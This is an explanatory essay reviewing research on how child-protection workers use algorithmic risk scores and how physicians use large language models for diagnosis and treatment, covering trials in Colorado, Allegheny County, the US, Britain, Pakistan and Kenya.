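Child-protection workers almost always know something that the risk score leaves out, whereas bail judges may or may not learn something extra in court. The best-studied scores in child protection rely on a family's past records, but the worker's decision concerns a report that someone has just phoned in.

### A phone call and a number from 1 to 20

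Child-protection agencies in the United States handle about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and they don't have enough staff to visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe how one large Colorado county chooses which ones to visit. Teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to review the latest reports. Someone reads the hotline's notes aloud, others look up the family's history, and the team agrees whether to send an investigator. About three quarters of these discussions take less than 15 minutes. The team sends an investigator in roughly 30 percent of cases, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

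The county's risk score, which runs from 1 to 20, estimates how likely the agency is to place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 means 14 percent, and a score of 20 means 48 percent. The model has an AUC of 0.76. It uses several hundred facts, most of them about the household's earlier contact with the agency, but not the new allegation.

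Workers could already look up nearly all the data the model uses. The score saves them from summarizing a long, disorganized file in a few minutes, and they add what the caller said, which isn't in the score. By law, the call sometimes determines whether they investigate. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no file and a score of 1. If the alleged conduct doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, they should not investigate, however high the score.

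### Removal from home is not the same as harm

The agency wants to protect children from harm, but the score predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home. Suppose 100 children have long files and a new complaint about missed school. Another 100 have almost no file, but for each one a caller has reported that a stepfather hits the child. The agency eventually removes 20 children in the first group and 5 in the second, so a score that ranks the first group higher predicts removal well. But if a visit this week would prevent injuries to 2 children in the first group and 10 in the second, the team should visit the second group first. The algorithm alone therefore performs well when judged on predicting removals but poorly when judged on preventing injuries.

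In interviews for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, raised similar objections. Some said children often enter foster care because of conflict with a parent rather than abuse. Another pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement raises the chance of the outcome the score predicts.

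The first version of Allegheny's tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Some workers objected to this too, because people sometimes report each other in retaliation, and a second call may be unrelated to the first. The county later dropped this outcome and predicted only removal. Its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score on the old model could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

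A score that predicts removal still gives workers some information about harm. Grimon and Mills checked the Colorado score against hospital records that its developers had never seen, and found that children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits that often go with maltreatment.

### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested the score in a randomized trial from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams could look up the score for a randomly chosen group of families but saw no score for the rest. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they could see it.

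To measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions, the researchers used statewide hospital records for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 injury-related hospital visits, and those in the group with scores averaged 0.06 fewer, a drop of 29 percent. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. The score also reduced the share of children with the most extreme hospital records from 1.6 to 0.5 percent, a difference the researchers estimate at about 20 children.

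Hospital visits for cancer and COVID didn't change, which makes it less likely that families stayed away from hospitals for fear of another report. The researchers hadn't yet decided to focus on the first year when they registered their plan for the trial, but the results were similar when they included everyone.

Teams with the score seem to have picked different families to investigate at each level of the score. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring children. The children they chose not to investigate later suffered less harm than those passed over by teams without the score, although the difference was only borderline significant. Investigators with the score also found injuries more often among the children they visited, in about 11 percent of cases compared with 6 percent without it.

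The teams' notes offer some clues about how this happened. When teams had the score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. They were also 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate," which suggests they were comparing the new allegation with the family's history. Both changes are small, and the first isn't quite statistically significant. The researchers also chose the groups of words to fit their theory, after two broader searches of the notes had found no patterns.

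Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score summarized the family's history and let the team give more attention to the call. They can't rule out that any reminder to think about the family's past would have worked as well.

### A score-only rule that nobody tried

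The trial shows augmentation, since teams did better with the score than without it. To test for synergy, the researchers also needed to know how well the score would have done without a team. The law did not allow the county to decide by the score alone, so the researchers estimated its performance from the children whose teams had no score.

Suppose there are 100 such children and the teams investigated 30 of them. A rule with the same capacity would investigate the 30 with the highest scores. Suppose also that 12 children are in both groups.

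| Who would investigate | Children | Harm the researchers assume under the score-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both the team and the rule | 12 | Same as in the hospital records |
| Neither | 52 | Same as in the hospital records |
| Only the team | 18 | Same as in the hospital records, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Only the rule | 18 | Harm in the hospital records, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

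The third row deliberately favors the algorithm by assuming that these 18 children would have been no worse off without a visit. The fourth row assumes that a visit helps. Nobody knows how much, so the researchers tried benefits from zero to four standard deviations of their harm index, which combines injuries with other kinds of hospital visit. They consider anything above one standard deviation unrealistic. Even the children the agency placed in foster care differed from the rest by less than half a standard deviation.

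For realistic benefits, teams with the score did better than this generous version of the score-only rule, but the difference was well within the margin of error. For larger benefits, the two did about equally well. These estimates do not justify the claim in the paper's abstract that the comparison confirms that people and the algorithm complement each other. The trial is good evidence that the score helped the teams, but only weak evidence that they did better than the score alone would have.

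Grimon and Mills also looked at children with a score of 20 whom the team decided not to investigate. These decisions resemble overrides, although the score came without a recommendation. When teams had no score, these children later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The figure was 0.44 lower when teams could see the score, a borderline result (p = 0.07). Teams passed over about as many high-scoring children with the score as without it, but with it they were apparently better at recognizing which ones were safe. Making teams investigate every child with a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth and, on these figures, prevented little additional harm.

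### When Allegheny County displayed the wrong scores

A software error in Allegheny County let researchers see what workers did when a score was wrong. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate, and another estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home if it did. Workers saw a single number from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gave for any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

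For more than a year after the launch, the software sometimes read a zero where the database held a larger number, so a parent with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were off by only a little, and more were too low than too high. Workers didn't know about the problem, but they could still open the correct records and see facts that the score would normally have taken into account.

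De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later studied 10,946 reports in more detail. They compared reports for which the software should have displayed the same score, accounting for the type of allegation, the time of year and which worker took the call.

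When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct, even though workers who simply followed the screen would have investigated fewer of these families. The investigations seem to have been justified, because they led the county to offer services or reopen an earlier case more often than investigations of comparable families did. When the displayed score was too high, the odds of an investigation rose by about a fifth, and there was no clear sign that the additional investigations were unnecessary.

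The error did not affect families at random, so it is an imperfect natural experiment. Families whose scores came out too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score, and workers may have responded to that danger without noticing anything odd about the score. The study therefore shows that workers didn't blindly follow the score, but it can't measure how much of each error they corrected.

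The flag may have influenced workers more than the score did. When a report should have been flagged, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whether or not the flag appeared. But they investigated the 41 reports flagged by mistake more often than unflagged reports, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. This looks like over-reliance, although 41 reports are too few to be sure. Because workers need a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool, they may follow it even when they have doubts.

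Workers also took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 77 percent of the reports that should have carried the flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the others, down from 61 percent. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that workers hired after the tool arrived followed it more closely than those who had done the job without it, but found no evidence that experienced workers compensated better for the wrong scores.

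These overrides worked in unusually favorable conditions, because the score was wrong for a reason anyone could find in the file. It is harder to judge that a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular family, and the episode does not show how well workers do that.

### Fewer racial differences, at some cost in accuracy

Cheng and colleagues studied those more ordinary disagreements. They calculated what would have happened if Allegheny County had followed a rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared this with what workers did. They used the corrected scores, so the software error doesn't count against the algorithm. They left out reports where workers had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate.

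| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points | 49.7% |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points | 46.5% |
| Score alone, 2016–18 | 71% | 51% | 20 points | 51.0% |

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been more than twice as large under the score alone as it was under workers with the tool. The cut-off of 15 makes the score look worse than most other cut-offs would, but the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried. Fogliato and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the same number of families would be investigated under the score alone as under the workers, and found a gap of 15 points for the score alone and 9 for the workers.

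When the rule made the same recommendation, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child. Of the children the rule would have investigated, workers did not investigate 31 percent of the Black children and 35 percent of the white children. Of those the rule would not have investigated, workers investigated 45 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children. (The 40 percent figure comes from the study's totals, because one percentage in its text appears to be a mistake.) These figures suggest that workers did not narrow the gap by being especially doubtful about high scores for Black children.

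The racial gap shrank because workers departed from the score so often for children of all races. Tossing a coin for each child would eliminate the gap, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the workers' overrides were good. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that workers responded to the score in much the same way regardless of the child's race, and that other facts in the case accounted for the smaller gap.

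The workers' explanations fit this. Many of them thought the tool gave too high a score to families who had used a lot of public services, and Black families in the county are more likely to have long records of using them. The researchers watched one caseworker handle a report with a score of 20 about a child who was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. A supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome." The study couldn't measure how much danger the children were in, so we don't know whether the smaller gap is an improvement.

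The last column of the table is the clearest evidence from child welfare that workers with a score predict worse than the score alone. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this standard, workers with the tool were right 4.5 percentage points less often than the score. Before the tool arrived, workers were right 5.5 points less often than the score would have been. A one-point change between two different periods is too small to show that the tool helped them predict.

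This is a strange measure of accuracy. Most children in these reports probably experience neither outcome, and if so, a county could beat both the workers and the score by investigating nobody. But this flaw doesn't explain why the workers were less accurate than the algorithm, because they investigated slightly fewer children than the rule would have, which should have raised their accuracy. They were worse at identifying the children who would later be removed from home or reported again.

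The workers' decisions also affected the outcomes. An investigation can lead to a removal, which makes the decision to investigate look right, but a family that nobody visits may be more likely to prompt another call, which makes the decision not to visit look wrong. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Cheng and colleagues' main reply is that workers were asking whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was using drugs and whether the child felt safe that day, not trying to predict removals or further reports. This defense is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the workers were better at protecting children, because the Allegheny data contain no independent measure of harm. The Colorado researchers had such a measure, but the comparison with the score alone was too imprecise to settle the question.

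Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dismiss the comparison with the score alone as purely theoretical, because the tool wasn't designed to work without people. They compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear effect of the tool on racial gaps, but they studied a shorter period and used a different method.

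Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that workers made fewer errors of both kinds after they got the tool, for Black and white children alike. The researchers defined errors by whether children were later removed from home, so this result has the same weakness as the accuracy figures above. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also lead the research program behind such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial.

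### Trials and transcripts from other counties

The newest studies don't include an algorithm-only comparison, so they can show at most that people decide better with an algorithm than without one. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score along with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, while little changed for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no sign that it widened racial gaps.

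Officials in Northampton used the score to do more for the children it ranked highest, whereas the Colorado teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. A single mechanism is therefore less likely to explain both successes. The measures of success also differ. Later reports measure harm less directly than hospital visits do, and a child in foster care spends less time in the home that prompted the first report.

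Some other counties saw much less change. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one report. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and chose the less intrusive kind of investigation more often. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk reports and faded over time. Because the study compares morning teams with afternoon teams, it can't show whether either did better than the score alone.

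For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a score, and teams could see it in a randomly chosen part of these meetings. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to the family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score.

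These transcripts can't show whether the workers were right to keep their decisions. The score did lack the new allegation, so "it only knows the past" was a fair criticism. But workers could say the same about any score they disliked, and the researchers had no outcome data to show when the criticism was justified. Counting changed decisions can also miss some of a score's effects. In the larger Colorado trial, the benefit seems to have come from how teams discussed a case, and the count would miss any effect on a team that hadn't yet made a decision.

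### What seems to help

How information is divided between the person and the algorithm is probably the most important condition. The radiologists and their AI read the same X-ray. In child protection, the score summarizes the file, but the worker has also heard about the call. A worker can still double count the old reports, but the allegation is new information, and the Colorado workers knew the score left it out because their training had covered what the model included. Many of the bail judges also had facts their score lacked, but they gave weight to the wrong ones.

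The allegation also helps workers because it bears directly on their decision. A caller who has seen a parent hit a child has described what the agency exists to prevent, whereas a judge can learn little from a telephone number about whether a defendant will offend. The score seems to help most when the file is long and the case is confusing, and it adds little when the allegation is clear or the law dictates the answer.

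The Colorado teams also had to agree on a decision, and they received the score without a recommendation. Discussion may catch one person's mistake, and workers who don't need permission to disagree may be less likely to follow a wrong score, as the 41 mistaken flags in Allegheny suggest. But no trial has varied these arrangements, so we don't know how much each contributes. Douglas County's teams had a similar score, also based on past records without the new allegation, and discussed it in much the same way, but it rarely changed their decisions.

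## How doctors use a language model's diagnosis

The child-protection teams in Colorado received a family's score as a single number, without having to ask for it. A doctor who wants a diagnosis from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, has to write to it first. The answer depends on what the doctor writes and usually runs to several paragraphs.

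### Four chances to lose the right diagnosis

Suppose a patient has a fever, a rash and aching joints, and the doctor suspects a common virus. The doctor has to decide whether to consult the model and what to ask, since "What else could cause this?" will probably get a different answer from "How long does this virus last?" The doctor also has to choose which details to include. A recent trip abroad may be decisive, but the model can't take it into account if the doctor leaves it out. Then the doctor has to read the answer, which may list the right disease fourth out of eight and sound equally confident about all of them. Finally, the doctor has to decide whether to give up the first diagnosis.

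When a doctor consults a model, modest losses at each step can use up most of the model's advantage. Suppose a doctor working alone would correctly diagnose 60 of 100 difficult cases. The model, given the whole record, would get 86 right, including 32 of the 40 that the doctor gets wrong. That gives it 32 chances to correct the doctor. If the doctor asks for a diagnosis in only three quarters of those cases, 24 chances remain. If the doctor mentions the decisive fact in three quarters of those, 18 remain. If the doctor spots the right disease in two thirds of the answers, 12 remain. If the doctor then changes the diagnosis half the time, the model has corrected 6. The doctor ends up with 66 right diagnoses, 20 fewer than the model, even if the model's mistakes never mislead the doctor.

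Doctors differ greatly in what they tell the model about a case. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 American physicians who had worked through written cases with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some pasted in the whole case. Others pasted only parts of it, wrote their own summary or typed short queries, as they would with a search engine. One who summarized wanted to keep the model from "going down rabbit holes," and another didn't want to feel that the model was doing all the thinking. But a physician who tried both methods found that the model picked up on details in the full text that were missing from the summary. A summary contains what the doctor already considers important, so the model may not receive a detail the doctor has overlooked.

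A doctor's question can also pass the doctor's mistake on to the model. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes an experiment by Selin Everett and colleagues in which a version of GPT-4 answered either before or after the doctor. When the doctor went first, the model's answer contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently, compared with 3 percent when the model went first. The figures come from 58 cases that the researchers examined afterward, but the difference is very large.

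A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. Suppose a doctor is 60 percent sure of a diagnosis, and an independent model would agree 80 percent of the time if the diagnosis is right and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong. Agreement should raise the doctor's confidence to 80 percent. If the model instead repeats the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases, whatever the evidence, and makes an independent diagnosis in the rest, agreement should raise confidence only to 67.5 percent.

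Doctors may also ask a model to suggest possible diagnoses, which models do less well than naming the final one. German trainees in general practice interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) typically formed their own view first, then used a model to check it or to suggest other possibilities. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 cases, revealing each in stages. With complete information, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time, according to Medical Economics, but more than 80 percent of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. The second figure depends heavily on what counts as an appropriate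 list. Still, a doctor looking for ideas early in a case shouldn't expect the accuracy that models reach with the complete file.

### An American trial from 2023

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. The trial ran from late November to late December 2023. Twenty-six physicians had finished their training, and 24 were residents still in training. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

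The cases came from real patients and included each patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked every part without knowing which group a physician was in. They gave up to 2 points for the final diagnosis and up to 12 for the findings for and against.

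The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -4 to 8, so the trial found no clear benefit but doesn't rule out a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, and the researchers estimated its lead over the unassisted physicians at 16 points. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so the result is out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but it is still evidence of how little doctors can gain from using a model that scores much better than they do.

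The size of GPT-4's lead is the least certain part of the result. The estimate comes from three attempts at six cases, or 18 answers, and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers refined their prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 the whole case, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Answers also earned marks for thoroughness, and a program can list findings much faster than a doctor typing under a time limit. A 16-point lead on this scale doesn't mean that 16 more patients in 100 would get the right diagnosis.

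Written cases also favor the model because other clinicians have already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that text-only tests make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf" and that the conclusions of such studies are scientifically invalid. This is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4 was a better diagnostician than a practicing doctor, and Goh and colleagues themselves warn against using GPT-4 without physician oversight. The objection is weaker against the comparison between the two groups of physicians, who worked from the same text. But because the physicians couldn't look at the patient or ask another question, they had almost no information that GPT-4 lacked, and so few facts with which to correct it.

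### Where the advantage went

The trial didn't test why access to GPT-4 helped so little. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) lists the explanations that researchers have proposed, including that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it. The paper notes that all of these explanations remain hypotheses.

Siden and colleagues later checked part of the first explanation in the trial's chat logs. They expected physicians who pasted in the whole case to score higher, since GPT-4 then had nearly the same facts as when the researchers prompted it. But across 95 diagnostic cases, none of the four approaches was associated with higher scores. Physicians chose their own approach, so if they pasted in the whole case mainly when they found it hard, that could have hidden a real benefit. Still, if giving GPT-4 the full case were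 enough, the physicians who did so should have come much closer to its score of 92 than the others did. Much of the loss probably came after GPT-4's answer was on the screen, which would resemble the radiologists' underweighting.

In a British replication, Healy and colleagues found signs of a large loss at the first step. Twenty-two physicians answered questions on four written cases, two of them with a language model. They scored 73.7 percent with the model and 66.3 percent without it. The American trial did not rule out a gain of about 7 points, so the two results don't conflict. The assisted physicians still scored 21.3 points below the model alone, so the model must have scored about 95 percent. In their logged conversations with the model, the physicians put only 30 percent of the questions to it directly.

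If the physicians had copied the model's answers to 30 percent of the questions and answered the rest without help, they would have averaged about 75 percent (66.3 + 0.3 × 28.7), close to what they scored. Failing to ask the model could therefore explain almost the whole shortfall. It may explain less, because physicians probably asked about the questions they found hardest, where help is more useful, and one answer can help with several questions.

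### When doctors kept up with the model

Doctors came much closer to the model's performance in a trial that tested decisions about a patient's care rather than diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, by several of the same researchers, covers 92 American physicians who worked through five cases, learning the facts in stages as they would in a hospital. Decisions about care often have no single right answer. For example, whether to biopsy a suspicious spot on a lung immediately depends partly on whether the patient is likely to come back for a later appointment.

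Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on average, physicians without it scored 35.7 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent. The adjusted gain from using GPT-4 was 6.5 points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 10.2). Assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone differed by less than a point, but the data are compatible with either leading by several points.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and tended to score higher when they wrote more, and they lost no points for wrong suggestions. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the gain fell to 3.7 points but remained significant. The groups differed little on a separate rating of how much harm their answers might do. Physicians interviewed by Siden and colleagues generally disliked GPT-4's answers to this kind of case, which they found too broad, and said they relied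 more on their own experience. Because the scale gave credit for every sensible consideration, it may have rewarded answers that doctors found unhelpful.

A plan may also be easier to improve than a diagnosis. A doctor can add a suggested blood test to a plan without removing anything, but accepting a new diagnosis usually means abandoning the old one. This is speculation, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) cautions that the two trials also differed in the information available and in how graders scored the answers.

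In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues trained 60 physicians in Pakistan to use language models, then gave a random half of them access to one. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it averaged 42.6 percent. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

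| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, diagnosis | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| British, diagnosis | 66 | 74 | about 95 | 26% |
| Pakistani, diagnosis, trained doctors | 43 | 71 | about 83 | 71% |
| American, treatment decisions | 36 | 43 | 44 | 91% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between unassisted doctors and the model the assisted doctors closed. Comparisons between trials are rough because the cases and scoring differed. Both groups in the Pakistani trial had the training, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to the result. The Pakistani doctors also scored much lower without the model, and people struggling with a case have less reason to defend their first answer. None of these trials found synergy, since in each one the model alone scored at least as well as doctors who used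 it.

### When the model's advice is wrong

Doctors who readily accept a model's good advice may also accept its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically.

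Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to look at a diagnosis from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Half the physicians got GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

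Physicians with the correct recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on a scale much like the one in Goh's trial, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

These averages understate the effect of the flawed recommendations, because they include the other three cases, where the advice was sound. If physicians in both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed recommendations lowered accuracy by about 29 points where they appeared, from roughly 90 to 62 percent. So physicians resisted the wrong advice, or never looked at it, more often than they followed it. But despite their 20 hours of training, they followed it often enough to make many errors that doctors with sound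 advice avoided.

The trial had no group without a model, so it shows only how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also tested them without advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

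Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, a far higher share than anyone would accept from a working tool. If wrong advice causes a 29-point loss and a model gives it in 5 cases out of 100, the average loss is only about 1.5 points. This assumes that doctors are as likely to catch an error when errors are rare as when they are frequent. They may not be, because a long run of good answers gives a busy doctor little reason to keep checking.

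### Why more trust or less trust doesn't fix it

Doctors with similar training made both errors across Qazi's two trials. In the first trial, they missed or rejected enough good advice to finish 11.5 points behind the model, and in the second, they accepted bad advice. Only teaching doctors to trust the model more would reduce the first error but worsen the second, and only warning them that it makes mistakes would do the opposite.

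Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on the diagnosis of 40 patients. The model is right in 28 cases and the doctor in the other 12. At first, the doctor switches to the model's diagnosis in half the cases where the model is right and half the cases where it is wrong.

| What the doctor does | Good advice rejected | Bad advice followed | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in half of all disagreements | 14 | 6 | 20 |
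| Hears "trust it more," switches in three quarters | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Hears "trust it less," switches in one quarter | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Learns to tell good advice from bad | 7 | 3 | 10 |

In the last row, the doctor switches in 21 of the 28 cases where the model is right and in 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. Only this doctor makes fewer errors of both kinds. The total number of switches rises only from 20 to 24, so a hospital that counted how often doctors accepted the model's advice would hardly notice the improvement.

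In this example, urging doctors to trust the model more prevents four wrong diagnoses overall, because the model is right in most of the 40 disagreements. If it were right in only 12, the same advice would raise the number of wrong diagnoses from 20 to 24. A model may well be more accurate than doctors for some diseases and less accurate for others, in which case general advice about trust will be right for some patients and wrong for others. The errors may also differ in seriousness, because the patient ends up worse off than without the model only when the doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

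Doctors need a way to tell whether the advice is sound in each case. Fluency doesn't help, because a model writes as smoothly about a wrong diagnosis as about a right one. Explanations did little for synergy on average, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. It is more promising to compare the answer with something the model didn't see, such as a new test result or a colleague's independent opinion. Such checks take time, and people defer to an AI more often when its answer is hard to verify.

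### Trials with real patients in Kenya

The largest tests with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, avoids one of the four losses because clinicians don't have to decide whether to ask it for help. According to epocrates, the model reads each note as the clinician types it and shows a green, yellow or red signal if it finds a problem with the diagnosis or treatment. The clinician then chooses what to adopt. The model still has only what the clinician writes down, so it lacks the answers to any questions nobody asked the patient.

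*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits to these clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. These results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use it.

A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) covers 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of visits with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, according to ReachMD.

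Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes as more complete, the diagnoses as more appropriate and the treatment plans as sounder when the tool was in use. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, also reports in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the tool improved decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes. Some of the improvement may be in the notes more than in the care, since a tool that flags gaps in notes will tend to make them fuller.

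The trial could easily have missed a real benefit to patients, because so few treatments failed in either group. If the tool cut failures by 15 percent, about as much as it seemed to cut errors in the earlier study, a group of some 4,850 patients would have about 82 failures instead of 97. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. A clinician quoted in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* says the tool caught a child's condition that she would have missed, and a specialist then confirmed it. A few such cases could matter a great deal to the families without measurably changing the trial's main result.

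The Kenyan studies change the conclusion suggested by Goh's trial. Clinicians in ordinary clinics, who could see and question their patients, made better decisions with a model's help, which is evidence of augmentation. The studies can't show whether these clinicians did better or worse than the model would have alone, because no patient's treatment depended on the model alone. The randomized trial among them also used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A stronger model should give better advice, but clinicians still have to notice it and decide when to act on it.

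In a more recent study, a Google chatbot took the patient's history itself, so no information could be lost in a doctor's summary. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched the conversations at one hospital and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand. They corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. The study, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether doctors made better diagnoses from the chatbot's histories than they would have from their own.

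## Ways of combining human and machine judgment that do better

In most of the studies so far, one person received a machine's output and decided alone how much weight to give it. Some researchers have instead used a formula to combine the two judgments, or decided in advance which cases go to the machine and which to a person. Others have left the decision to the person but changed when the machine's answer arrives, or told people afterward whether they or the machine had been right.

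### Letting a formula merge the judgments

In mechanical combination, a person judges a case without seeing the machine's output, the machine judges it separately, and a fixed formula combines the two judgments. People still collect and interpret the facts, which Sawyer thought they could do well. The formula does the weighing because people tend to do it badly.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested combining diagnoses from physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practice on cases that other doctors submit. Physicians had contributed 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and the researchers had five language models make lists from the same text. Software then matched different names for the same disease.

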